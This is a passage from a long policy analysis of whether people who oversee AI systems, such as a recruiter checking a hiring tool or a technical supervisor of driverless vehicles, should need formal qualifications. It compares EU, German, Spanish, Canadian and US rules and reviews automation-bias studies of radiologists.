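A formal qualification can be checked before oversight begins. When an employer uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, an inspector who has never seen the tool can confirm the overseeing recruiter's diploma with her university. Judging her by how she has overridden the tool takes months of records, and by then the tool may have ranked thousands of applicants. The employer could test her sooner by planting errors in the tool's output for her to catch, but somebody has to build that test for each tool, and nobody yet knows how a new tool tends to fail.

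Germany checks driverless vehicle operations in advance. Under the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022), these vehicles may use public roads only inside an operating area that an authority has approved. The vehicle's keeper, typically a transport company, applies for the approval and must declare that its staff meet the ordinance's requirements. The authority may approve the area only if the staff meet them. The keeper must then report every change of staff without delay, and the authority can inspect at any time. If the staff no longer meet the requirements, the authority must revoke the approval and the vehicles may no longer use public roads, even if they have never been in a collision.

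Under the AI Act, by contrast, the recruiter's employer can appoint her without asking anyone. The German check is less strict than it looks, however. The ordinance requires the keeper to submit certificates of good conduct and extracts from the driving registers, but the engineering diploma only if the authority asks for it.

### Independence from the employer

In the worked example for CV screening, the recruiter's employer wrote her tests and chose the pass marks. The employer has a reason to make the tests easy, because it wants its vacancies filled and would have to pay for more training or find someone else if she failed. A university or licensing body has no stake in how quickly those vacancies are filled, and it can hold people from every employer to the same standard.

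Outside certifiers have interests too, since they earn more in fees when the law obliges more people to seek certification. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, points out in its entry in the Lobbyregister des Bundestages (2025) that German emissions law defines 18 fields of expertise for the specialists who examine industrial plants, and that none of them is cybersecurity. It asks for a cybersecurity field to be added. The gap may well be dangerous, but the association's members sell inspection and certification, so they would probably gain from the change.

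### Professional duty and the threat of losing a licence

A professional licence can give an overseer backing against an employer that knowledge of the work alone would not. If a hospital manager tells a radiologist to accept every output of a scanning tool, she can answer that this would breach her duty to her patients and put her licence at risk. The manager can threaten her job, but the licensing body can stop her from practising anywhere, so she has a strong reason to refuse and the manager has a reason not to ask.

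The argument applies only to qualifications that somebody can withdraw for misconduct, which excludes most degrees. No university will revoke the recruiter's degree because she approved a bad shortlist, and HR staff generally need no licence. The threat of losing a qualification may also discourage overseers from overriding the AI. If most radiologists follow the tool, one who overrides it and is wrong may have more to explain than one who followed it. This depends largely on whether her profession treats an honest override as good practice.

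The law can also protect overseers directly, whether or not they hold a licence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the handling of personal data and monitors compliance. Under Article 38(3), the organisation may not tell the officer how to do these tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for doing them. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance, who must suffer no disadvantage within the organisation for fulfilling her duties properly.

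Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires overseers to have authority and support but gives them no such protection. Legislators could add it without requiring a diploma. The recruiter could then refuse more safely, but she would still have no professional code to appeal to and no licence to lose if she gave in.

### A clear line for courts and insurers

If a job applicant sues over a bad ranking by an AI tool, a court may have to decide whether the recruiter overseeing the tool had "the necessary competence". It would probably need evidence on the tool, her work and what a competent person would have noticed. If the law required a particular certificate, the court could first ask whether she held it. An insurer could ask the same question on a form before agreeing to cover the employer.

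Formal qualification requirements can make it clear who is eligible, even if an experienced technician may think the result unfair. German inspection law, which is not about AI, provides an example. In *Auswirkung des Deutschen Qualifikationsrahmens (DQR) auf zugelassene Überwachungsstellen (ZÜS)* (2021), ZLS, the German states' central office for safety engineering, considers whether master craftsmen and technicians meet the qualification requirements for specialist staff at approved inspection bodies. It answers "Nein" ("no"), although Germany's national qualifications framework places their certificates at the same level as a bachelor's degree.

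A formal qualification requirement settles who may do the job. A qualified overseer can still be careless, and the court would then have to look at her actual work to decide whether she did it properly.

### Germany's supervisor for driverless vehicles

The German ordinance on driverless vehicles is a useful example because it requires a named qualification for the job of overseeing an autonomous system. German road traffic law calls the overseer a technical supervisor. This must be a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve its driving manoeuvres, possibly from a control room miles away. The ordinance does not implement Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, because the Act leaves road vehicles largely to EU vehicle-approval law.

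Section 14(1) sets four conditions for the supervisor:

- She has a degree in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering, or is a state-certified technician in one of these subjects.
- She has successfully completed the manufacturer's training on the vehicle.
- She has a valid driving licence for that class of vehicle.
- She is reliable, which the authority judges from a certificate of good conduct and her driving records. More than three penalty points rule her out.

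The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* gives the government's general aim as bringing such vehicles into regular operation. That aim explains the ordinance as a whole, but not why the supervisor needs a degree. Section 14 gives no reason for this requirement, although one of the supervisor's duties suggests one. When a vehicle has put itself into a minimal-risk condition, usually by stopping somewhere safe, the supervisor must investigate what triggered this and whether it was necessary before she lets the vehicle continue. If the cause was a defect, she must take over the driving manually until it has been repaired. Finding the cause of a fault is the kind of work that engineers train for, although deactivating a vehicle does not obviously require a degree.

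Under section 14(2), the supervisor may use helpers if the keeper agrees. The helpers do not need a degree, but they must have three years' professional experience in transport or motor vehicles. At least once a year, they must also attend the manufacturer's training on handling the vehicle and on any major changes to it. The training ends with a practical test that includes simulated faults, and the supervisor has to document that they passed.

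The ordinance requires the helpers to be tested every year on how they deal with failures, but sets no interval for the supervisor to repeat her own training, which she could have completed several software updates ago. The drafters seem to have treated her degree as a substitute for repeated testing, although the two demonstrate different things.

Bitkom, a digital industry association, wants to change section 14. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) argues that a general academic degree is not sufficient proof that someone can interact safely with a specific driving system. Bitkom also argues that the section groups together different kinds of work, requires formal degrees that have no direct bearing on operational support tasks, and excludes capable people without measurably improving safety. It proposes letting an organisation act as the technical supervisor,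 with different people performing separate tasks on its behalf. It cites the United Kingdom's model of an operator for vehicles with "no user in charge", and industry documents that separate remote help for the vehicle from communication with people.

Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies, and its paper also asks for relief from several other duties, including a full inspection of each vehicle every 90 days. The paper offers no figures to support its claim about safety. Its claim about capable people is too broad, because section 14(2) lets experienced helpers do much of the work without a degree. The claim is fair for the supervisor's job, which a helper who has passed ten annual tests in a row still can't take without going back to college.

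The argument from professional duty would be weaker if an organisation could be the supervisor. A named engineer who releases a vehicle too early has to answer for it. When several employees each do part of the task for a company, nobody may feel responsible for the decision. Gaube and colleagues found this diffusion of responsibility in their hiring example. Bitkom does want clearly assigned roles, which could prevent the problem if the person in each role had a duty they could not pass on to the company.

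Even Bitkom would keep some formal qualifications. The ordinance requires the people responsible for maintenance to have a master craftsman's certificate in vehicle mechanics, or an engineering or technician's qualification with three years' relevant work, plus the manufacturer's training. Bitkom says this creates an artificial skills shortage. It would accept a relevant apprenticeship, such as mechatronics, and training on the product. Its proposal lowers the formal requirement and gives more weight to knowledge of the particular vehicle.

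A law of 12 May 2026 amended the ordinance three months after Bitkom's paper appeared. The amended text still requires the supervisor to be a natural person with the degree or technician's certificate.

### Controllers, compliance officers and data protection officers

EU rules for three roles combine formal qualifications with other evidence of competence, in different proportions. Air traffic controllers, licensed under Regulation (EU) 2015/340, guide aircraft in real time. A medical device manufacturer's responsible person and a data protection officer do work closer to what the Dagstuhl framework calls compliance oversight. None of the three oversees AI as such, but all of them have to notice when something is going wrong and act on it.

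| Role and rule | What the person needs at the start | What the rule requires later |
|---|---|---|
| Technical supervisor, AFGBV section 14(1) | Engineering degree or technician's certificate; manufacturer's training | No repeat training or test at a set interval |
| Supervisor's helper, AFGBV section 14(2) | Three years' work in transport or motor vehicles | Training at least yearly, with a practical test on simulated faults |
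| Air traffic controller, Regulation (EU) 2015/340 | Approved training, medical certificate and licence; no university degree | Refresher training and a fresh assessment at least every three years |
| Person responsible for regulatory compliance, Article 15 of the Medical Device Regulation | Relevant degree and one year's experience, or four years' experience without a degree | No repeat assessment |
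| Data protection officer, Article 37(5) GDPR | Expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, and the ability to perform the tasks; no named diploma | The employer must provide the resources to maintain her expertise |

An air traffic controller's licence carries ratings for types of work, such as radar control of aircraft approaching an airport, and a unit endorsement for a particular place and position. A controller with the right rating who moves from Munich to Madrid must still train and pass an assessment at the new unit before working there. The endorsement lasts no more than three years. To renew it, she must have worked enough hours, completed refresher training and passed another assessment. Her employer draws up the scheme covering these requirements, and the authority must approve it.

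A similar system for hiring could give the recruiter a general licence to oversee AI tools and an endorsement for the specific tool she uses. She would lose the endorsement if she stopped using the tool for too long or failed a later test. The cost would be hard to justify for every employer. Europe has relatively few air traffic control organisations, each with its own training staff, whereas thousands of small firms may use the same hiring tool.

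Article 15 of the Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, is much less demanding. It accepts a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant scientific discipline. Because these fields teach very different things, the degree seems to serve as evidence that someone can master a complicated subject, rather than as proof of one particular skill. The required experience in regulatory affairs or quality management then shows that the person has begun to master this one. Graduates need one year of that experience and people without a degree need four, so the degree counts for three years of practice. An authority can check either route from documents.

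The GDPR comes closest to the task-based view. Article 37(5) refers to the data protection officer's ability to fulfil the tasks listed in Article 39, such as monitoring compliance and advising on impact assessments. A recital adds that the necessary level of knowledge depends on the organisation's data processing and the protection the data needs. A hospital group would therefore need a more expert officer than a small shop. This flexibility is sensible, but a qualification rule is meant to remove the uncertainty it creates, since the employer must judge the officer's expertise first and an authority or court may later disagree.

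### Certification of persons

An employer that wants outside proof of competence can rely on certification instead of a degree. ISO/IEC 17024 is an international standard for bodies that certify people. Under its 2012 edition, a certification scheme must include a description of the job and its tasks, the competence they require and any prerequisites for candidates. The certifier assesses each candidate against the scheme and must have rules for renewing, suspending and withdrawing certificates.

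A course certificate proves much less. The recruiter's half-day course from the tool's supplier might end with a certificate that she attended, or that she answered some questions on what the trainer had just told her. The trainer chooses the questions and usually wants customers to pass. The certificate may never expire, and probably nobody will withdraw it if she later performs badly. Under ISO/IEC 17024, a certifier that also sells training must treat the training as a threat to its impartiality and manage that threat. An accreditation body can check whether the certifier follows the standard, so an employer should ask whether the particular scheme is accredited before relying on its certificates.

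Spain's data protection authority runs a voluntary certification scheme for data protection officers, based on ISO/IEC 17024, although the GDPR requires no certificate. Organisations can ask for the certificate as outside proof of expertise, or appoint someone without it if they can judge expertise themselves.

For hiring tools, a certifier could take the recruiter's tasks from the table in the worked example and test every candidate on the same set of CVs. This would produce a formal qualification that attests to competence in those tasks, and it would reduce the employer's influence over the pass mark. But the standard governs how a certifier works and doesn't set the difficulty of the exam, so two accredited schemes for the same job could differ a good deal. A national exam also couldn't cover the quirks of every tool, so somebody would still have to test the recruiter on the one she uses.

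### Scarcity and cost

Staffing a control-room desk day and night takes 168 hours of work a week. With 40-hour contracts, that requires at least five people, even before holidays and illness. If all of them had to be engineers, a small bus company might not find enough. As worded, section 14(2) of the ordinance eases this problem because it lets one engineer rely on several helpers and sets no maximum. The person watching the screen at night may then be a helper, whose fitness for the work is judged by experience and a yearly test. The engineer's degree matters more for training, investigation and taking responsibility than for watching the screen.

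If few people can lawfully fill a post, overseers also gain some power, because the employer can't easily replace one who refuses to approve something. Under the German ordinance, a company that loses its only qualified supervisor may have to stop its vehicles until it finds another. That is costly for the company, but it is also one reason to take the overseer's refusal seriously. However, the same scarcity can tempt a company to pay a qualified person for her signature while someone else makes the decisions.

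### Syllabuses that lag behind the systems

The engineering subjects in section 14(1) do not include computer science. A computer science degree would therefore not qualify someone who helped write a vehicle's driving software to supervise that vehicle, but an aircraft engineer with no experience of machine learning could qualify after the manufacturer's training. The TÜV-Verband makes a similar complaint about cybersecurity. It proposes a new field of expertise, with a transition period of 36 months for approving the new experts, during which a hiring tool could change many times.

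Supporters of qualifications can reply that a degree should teach principles, and that product training can cover whatever has changed since. The German ordinance works this way, at least on paper, because the manufacturer trains every supervisor on the vehicle. But supporters who argue this concede that the degree is not enough, and they rely heavily on the manufacturer for the most up-to-date training. The manufacturer knows the system best but has a commercial reason to play down its faults, so its training is less independent than the degree.

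### Able people without the right certificate

Any clear qualification requirement will exclude some people who could do the job. Under the German ordinance, a master craftsman in vehicle mechanics can be responsible for maintaining a driverless vehicle but not for supervising it. A state-certified technician in automotive engineering may supervise it, but ZLS would not count technicians as qualified for specialist work at an inspection body. These requirements reflect the history of each profession and law, and are unlikely to match people's ability to oversee a particular machine.

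A rule that requires formal qualifications can still admit competent people who lack them. Article 15 of the Medical Device Regulation accepts four years' experience in place of a degree. A Bavarian rule on workplace safety, published on the state's legal database Gesetze Bayern, normally requires safety engineers to have practised as engineers for at least two years and then completed a recognised course. For the police, the highest service authority can make exceptions in individual cases and appoint an officer with the expertise that the tasks require. The candidate's immediate boss therefore doesn't make the decision. But every exception makes the rule harder to predict, and an authority considering one has to judge the person's competence for the tasks, as it would under a task-based rule.

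### False assurance

Managers may believe they have dealt with oversight once they have appointed someone with a formal qualification. They may then give her too many cases, stop checking whether she notices problems, or skip her training on new versions of the system, which her degree won't have covered. Under a rule that requires only a diploma, she would still pass every inspection, so an authority would have no way to discover these failures. None of these rules establishes that people with the required qualification catch more errors than people without it.

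The natural reply is to make qualifications expire and tie renewal to performance. Air traffic controllers already follow such a rule, as do the German supervisor's helpers, who have no degree but are tested on simulated faults every year. Extending this test to the supervisor would cost little, because the manufacturer already runs it. During inspections, the authority could then ask for a test result, which would be more recent than a diploma.

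## What laws, standards and regulators have chosen so far

Germany requires supervisors of driverless vehicles to hold an engineering degree or technician's certificate, but that rule covers one sector. None of the general instruments on AI or automated decisions compared here requires overseers to hold a named diploma. They differ on whether they specify overseers' tasks, abilities or training, whether they give overseers authority and protection from reprisals, and who checks compliance. The recruiter's employer has until December 2027 to decide what "necessary competence" means for her, and may be able to borrow from some of these texts.

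### A European standard still in draft

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards to support the AI Act. Providers don't have to follow them. But once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a product that meets it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

Part 1 of the standard EN 18229 originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency, according to an older entry at ISS, the Serbian standards institute. It now covers only logging, according to iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, and human oversight has its own Part 3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of the draft of Part 3, prEN 18229-3. DIN published it on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October, so the text can still change and does not yet give providers a presumption of conformity.

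The draft's contents list fits the task-based view quite well. It opens with the risks and includes clauses on the time available to react, overload and conflict, and reviewing who has been assigned to oversight. It then sorts oversight measures into three categories: reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. To write a task, a drafter needs a trigger, such as an alert, and a standard, such as a time limit.

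The draft covers the people who oversee a system in less detail. It has clauses on awareness of automation bias, on testing for it, and on training material for these "designated persons". Only the part on remote biometric identification has a clause headed as competency requirements, which concerns the people who manually review a match. The heading doesn't specify whether they need a test, a course or a degree.

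An earlier plan for the standard would have gone further. In its article *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the German engineering association VDE expected the standard to cover competency requirements that the provider would state in its instructions for use. If the final text keeps this idea, the software company would have to tell the recruiter's employer what she must be able to do. The employer could not easily ignore this, because Article 26(1) of the AI Act requires deployers to use high-risk systems according to the instructions. A voluntary standard for providers could therefore create a requirement for deployers. Providers would have mixed motives, however, because demanding requirements make a product harder to sell but also make it easier to blame the customer when something goes wrong.

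The standard would not directly bind the employer. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, it is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. These are mostly providers, although an employer that builds a tool for its own use also counts. The amended Act, as set out by Osborne Clarke, defines conformity assessment as a check on the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which includes Article 14 but not Article 26. An employer could therefore buy a tool that has passed its conformity assessment and still assign someone incompetent to oversee it.

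Two other drafts come closer to describing people. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) would apply to all types of organisation, including deployers, but only as guidance. CEN/CENELEC's *Competence requirements for AI ethicists professionals* covers a different job, the AI ethicist, and defines it by the knowledge, skills and attitudes that its tasks require. The public enquiry on that draft closed in December 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025). The European committee responsible for the ethicist draft is also responsible for the oversight standard, so it could use that draft as a model for overseers' competence requirements.

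### Spain: training followed by an evaluation

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to human oversight in December 2025 and planned to update it once the AI Act had been amended. The guide is based on work in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies work through the Act's requirements with the authorities.

The agency recommends a governance model that brings together business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. The provider supplies governance guides for the period of use, and the deployer adapts them to its own structure. The model includes training for everyone who works with the system, on three subjects:

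- the measures that the provider took in designing the system to meet the Act
- the interfaces through which people monitor it
- the governance model itself, including how the organisation manages risk

The training should come with an evaluation to check that people have absorbed it. In the guide's example of a smart insulin pump, the plan covers doctors and technicians, who must be able to supervise the system, and patients, who must know how to use it. The organisation pays special attention to training when a new version changes the data or the model. For the recruiter, this would mean a course on her particular tool, an assessment, and probably another round of both after a major update. This is more than the AI Act explicitly requires, and more than Germany's ordinance requires of its qualified supervisors after their initial training.

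AESIA also expects the people who make the final decision to be properly trained in the business process that the system supports. In its guide, AESIA treats this domain expertise as something people gain through training rather than prove with a diploma.

The evaluation is the weak point because the guide sets no pass mark and does not specify an examiner, so the employer could write an easy quiz. A quiz would also test the recruiter's memory of the course rather than her ability to find a misranked applicant. The guide does suggest a separate test with deliberate errors, which would come closer to measuring that ability. But its list of 32 documentation items has no separate entry for each overseer's performance, so an inspector who relied on the list might see only that an evaluation exists.

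The guide is firmer about the overseer's tasks. For high-risk uses, it generally recommends that a person validate each of the system's actions, even when there are many. The recruiter opens only the top twenty CVs, so the tool effectively rejects everyone else without her. If 300 people apply and she spends three minutes on each CV, full validation would take fifteen hours per vacancy. The employer would then lose most of the saving it bought the tool for, but if it gave her less time, it would be asking her to validate rankings she hadn't looked at.

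### The European Data Protection Supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises the EU's own institutions and is their competent authority under the AI Act. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives advice on overseeing automated decisions but expressly offers no legal interpretation. It adopts a simplified version of the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues and adds what an organisation should do to meet them.

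Its list of training contents is more detailed than Spain's. Overseers should learn how the system works, its limits, what they are expected to do, and which tools let them regain control. They should see examples of the system's failures and practise responding to the most common ones. They also need to know the aim of their work, including which kind of error matters more. In breast cancer screening, for example, a missed tumour is usually worse than a false alarm. When no answer is clearly right, they need criteria for a good decision. A trainer could turn most of this list into tasks, since it covers actions, tools and aims as well as knowledge.

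The EDPS also gives some support to the qualification-based view. It says that effective oversight of some systems, such as those in radiology and finance, may require an overseer with expertise in the field. It does not require a degree or licence as proof of that expertise, and it limits the point to decisions that an outsider could not understand or challenge.

The paper is strongest on authority, recommending that overseers be able to override a system without fearing explicit or implicit consequences from their employer. One of its examples is a Polish system that, between 2014 and 2019, sorted unemployed people into three groups to determine how much support they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change a person's group, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

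The EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover people as well as software. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone cannot show whether the officers relied on the system too much, since they would also agree with it often if it were usually right. An auditor would need to know what they did when it was wrong. The EDPS also calls for standard measures of how well overseers detect and correct errors, which suggests that it did not think adequate ones existed in 2025.

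### Literacy guidance without certificates

The European Commission published questions and answers on AI literacy in May 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, organisations do not need to issue a training certificate and can rely on internal records. The law firm CMS reads the guidance more strictly for high-risk systems. In *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, it says that training should fit each person's role and the risk, and that an employer that relies on user manuals is unlikely to meet the standard where safety or fundamental rights are at stake.

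Both describe Article 4 as it stood before the July 2026 amendment softened it. The advice on records remains useful. But while attendance lists can show that the company supported AI literacy, they can't show that the recruiter has the competence Article 26(2) requires for her particular tool. In Austria, RTR's guidance has so far repeated the article's requirements without defining them.

The amended Act calls for guidance on Article 26, but the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026 concern other parts of the Act. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes one set about which systems count as high-risk and another about transparency.

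### Protection from dismissal in platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers companies that organise work such as food delivery and taxi rides through an app. In almost the same words as the AI Act, Article 10 requires the people who oversee automated decisions to have the competence, training and authority necessary for the role, including the authority to override those decisions. The directive does not define competence either, and it does not require a diploma.

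The directive also requires that overseers be protected from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions. Suppose an overseer at a delivery company restores the accounts of fifty couriers whom the software had flagged for suspension, and her manager thinks this costs too much. The company may not dismiss her for it, but she may still struggle to prove why she lost her job if the company gives another reason, such as poor performance.

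The directive also specifies some of the oversight work. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual automated decisions affect workers and involve their representatives in the evaluation. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or ceasing to use it. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. These rules define the overseer's job more clearly than Article 26(2) of the AI Act does, and they let people outside management see the results.

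Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so overseers' protection will depend on how each country does this. The directive will not help the recruiter unless her employer is a platform of this kind. But a government could extend similar protection to her. Overseers are usually workers, and Article 2(11) of the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, lets member states keep or introduce laws that better protect workers' rights when employers use AI.

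### Meaningful involvement under data protection law

Data protection law addresses competence indirectly. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can avoid that restriction by having a person make the decision, so regulators have had to specify when a person's involvement is real.

In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines that require someone with the authority and competence to change a decision to oversee it and consider all the relevant data. The guidelines apply across the EU, and in 2025 the Dutch authority consulted on more detailed guidance of its own. In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. Under the UK regulator's guidance on AI, reviewers should weigh the system's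 recommendation, consider other factors and be able to override the recommendation.

Neither set of guidance requires a diploma or defines competence in detail. But if the recruiter confirms the tool's ranking because she can't judge it, the employer can't claim that a person made the decision, and applicants gain the legal safeguards for automated decisions. A regulator can reach that conclusion from how she used the rankings, whatever certificates she holds. Assessing her work this way is close to the task-based view in practice, but it usually happens after applicants have complained.

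### Government rules in Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. It sorts systems into four levels according to their likely impact. In the version of 2023, the required preparation of staff rises with the level:

- At level I, there is no training requirement.
- At level II, staff must have documentation on how the system is designed and works.
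- At level III, they must also complete training courses.
- At level IV, the courses must recur, and the department must have a way to verify that staff have completed them.

At the top two levels of Canada's scale, a person must make the final decision. The scale is easy to apply, but even at level IV departments only have to verify that people finished the course. From level II upwards, departments must have qualified experts, such as university researchers or specialist contractors, review the system itself, but the official who oversees it day to day needs no comparable credential.

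In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must train and assess the people who operate these systems, and provide for human oversight and accountability. Requiring assessment goes further than Canada's requirement for proof of attendance, but each agency designs its own assessment, and its chief AI officer can waive requirements in some cases. The memorandum doesn't apply to private employers.

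### Voluntary frameworks for organisations

The US standards institute NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that use it define roles for human oversight, and define, assess and document how operators become proficient with the system. The item on proficiency also mentions relevant certifications but names none. The framework contains nothing like the task, knowledge and skill statements in NIST's NICE framework for cybersecurity jobs.

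ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires an organisation to determine what competence its staff need, and to ensure they have it through appropriate education, training or experience. The organisation must also fill any gaps, check that its measures worked and keep evidence. Either the recruiter's degree in human resources or her fifteen years of hiring could therefore count, and neither would be compulsory.

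An organisation can ask an outside body to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, and an auditor will then examine the evidence. This reduces the risk that the organisation declares its staff competent without proof, but it still decides what competence each job needs. If it requires only a half-day course for a recruiter who oversees an AI system, the auditor may question that choice but will not normally test her on a set of CVs to see which errors she finds.

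### How the instruments compare

The entries for prEN 18229-3 reflect the clause headings of the August 2026 draft.

| Instrument and status | Tasks | Abilities and training | Diploma | Authority and protection | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26; binding | General functions, such as monitoring and overriding | Competence and training, undefined | Not required | Authority and support; no protection from dismissal | Deployer, then public authorities |
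| prEN 18229-3; voluntary draft | Review, response to alerts, monitoring | Training material; competency clause only for biometric reviewers | No heading | Functions for overriding and stopping; no heading on protection | Provider, or the body that assesses its system |
| AESIA guide; advice | Validate or correct each output | Training on system, interface and governance, with evaluation | Not required | Person makes the final decision; no protection | Provider and deployer |
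| EDPS paper; advice | Depend on the system | Detailed training list; domain expertise in some cases | Not required | Authority to override without fear of consequences | External auditors |
| Platform Work Directive; binding through national law | Evaluate effects on workers; override decisions | Competence and training, undefined | Not required | Authority; protection from dismissal and discipline | Platform with workers' representatives, then public authorities |
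| UK and EU data protection guidance | Weigh the recommendation and other relevant data | Competence to change the decision | Not required | Authority to change the decision; no protection | Data protection regulators |
| Canadian directive, 2023 version; binds departments | Make the final decision at levels III and IV | Training that increases with impact | Not required of overseers | Final decision at levels III and IV; no protection | Department; outside experts review the system |
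| US memorandum M-25-21; binds agencies | Left to the agency | Training and assessment | Not required | Human intervention; no protection | Agency |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework; voluntary | Left to the organisation | Operator proficiency, left to the organisation | Certifications mentioned, none named | Defined roles; no protection | Organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001; voluntary | Left to the organisation | Necessary competence, with evidence | Education is one accepted basis | Management assigns authority; no protection | Organisation, and an outside auditor if it seeks certification |

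None of the instruments compared here requires a diploma, but they only partly adopt the task-based view. Several name functions, such as overriding a decision, but none sets a level of performance, such as the share of errors an overseer must catch. They most often prescribe training, which is easy to require of every organisation and easy to document. An employer can buy a course without first working out what its overseer has to do.

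General AI rules tend to specify competences rather than qualifications partly because a rule that covers hiring, credit and medical devices could hardly name one suitable degree. Legislators who write for a single sector can name one, as Germany did for driverless vehicles. A radiologist who oversees a scanning tool still needs her licence to practise. General AI rules therefore add to the credentials a sector already requires, but offer little guidance on whether those credentials help with oversight.

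Legislators have been much readier to give overseers authority than to protect them when they use it. Only the Platform Work Directive legally requires protection from dismissal, while the EDPS recommends similar protection. Checks on overseers' competence are weak almost everywhere. The organisation that appoints an overseer usually also decides what she must know and whether she knows it. Supporters of formal qualifications want to remove this conflict of interest. Outside auditors reduce it only if they examine how she performs as well as the company's training records.

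## Whether credentials and experience predict who catches the machine's errors

Legally requiring overseers to hold a diploma makes oversight safer only if diploma holders catch more of the machine's errors than people without one. Supporters of formal qualifications expect this, while supporters of the task-based view expect only a weak link between holding a diploma and catching errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube and colleagues still list "Who is qualified to perform this oversight?" among the questions that need an answer.

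A recruiter's degree, years of practice and skill at spotting a machine's bad rankings are different things, so it matters which of them a study used to compare people. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can pair a scan whose correct reading they know with a wrong suggestion from the machine.

### Doctors with and without specialist training

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a credential. The researchers recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short description and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers labelled some as coming from an AI system.

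Thirty-nine radiologists (28%) rejected both wrong suggestions, compared with 22 of the other physicians (17%). But 38 radiologists (also 28%) gave the wrong diagnosis both times, as did 53 of the other physicians (42%). These shares imply that radiologists got about half of the misleading cases right and the others about 38%. A hospital that let only radiologists oversee the tool would catch more errors but still miss many.

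Wrong advice also lowered both groups' accuracy by a similar amount, about 40 percentage points for the radiologists and 38 for the others. The radiologists seem to have been more accurate because they read X-rays better in general, not because they resisted bad advice better. They did notice problems with the wrong suggestions, since they rated them well below the correct ones, by a gap more than twice as large as the other physicians'. They also gave lower ratings to advice with an AI label, but followed it just as often. An overseer who says she distrusts AI may therefore rely on it as much as anyone else.

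Two wrong suggestions per radiologist are too few to identify individuals who are easily misled. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of catching each error, a quarter would miss both by chance, which is close to the 28% who did.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with a similar task, but it gave only correct advice, so it can't show who catches errors. It did find that, among 222 physicians, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.2 times as high for radiologists as for the others, while years of professional experience made no measurable difference. When the advice came with a mark on the relevant part of the X-ray, the other physicians did about as well as the radiologists. A better display may not be a safe substitute for specialists, though, because the paper also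 cites earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on advice even when it was wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI outputs.

Nearly all of these comparisons are between people who already have a medical degree. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a chatbot trial that also included only physicians. The 44 participants, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, running the now dated GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the chatbot's suggestions for a randomly chosen group, whose diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial shows that a medical degree and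 a course in AI literacy don't fully protect doctors from being misled by such errors. It can't show how much worse people without a degree would have done, because none took part.

### Years of practice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from being misled by an AI's errors. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

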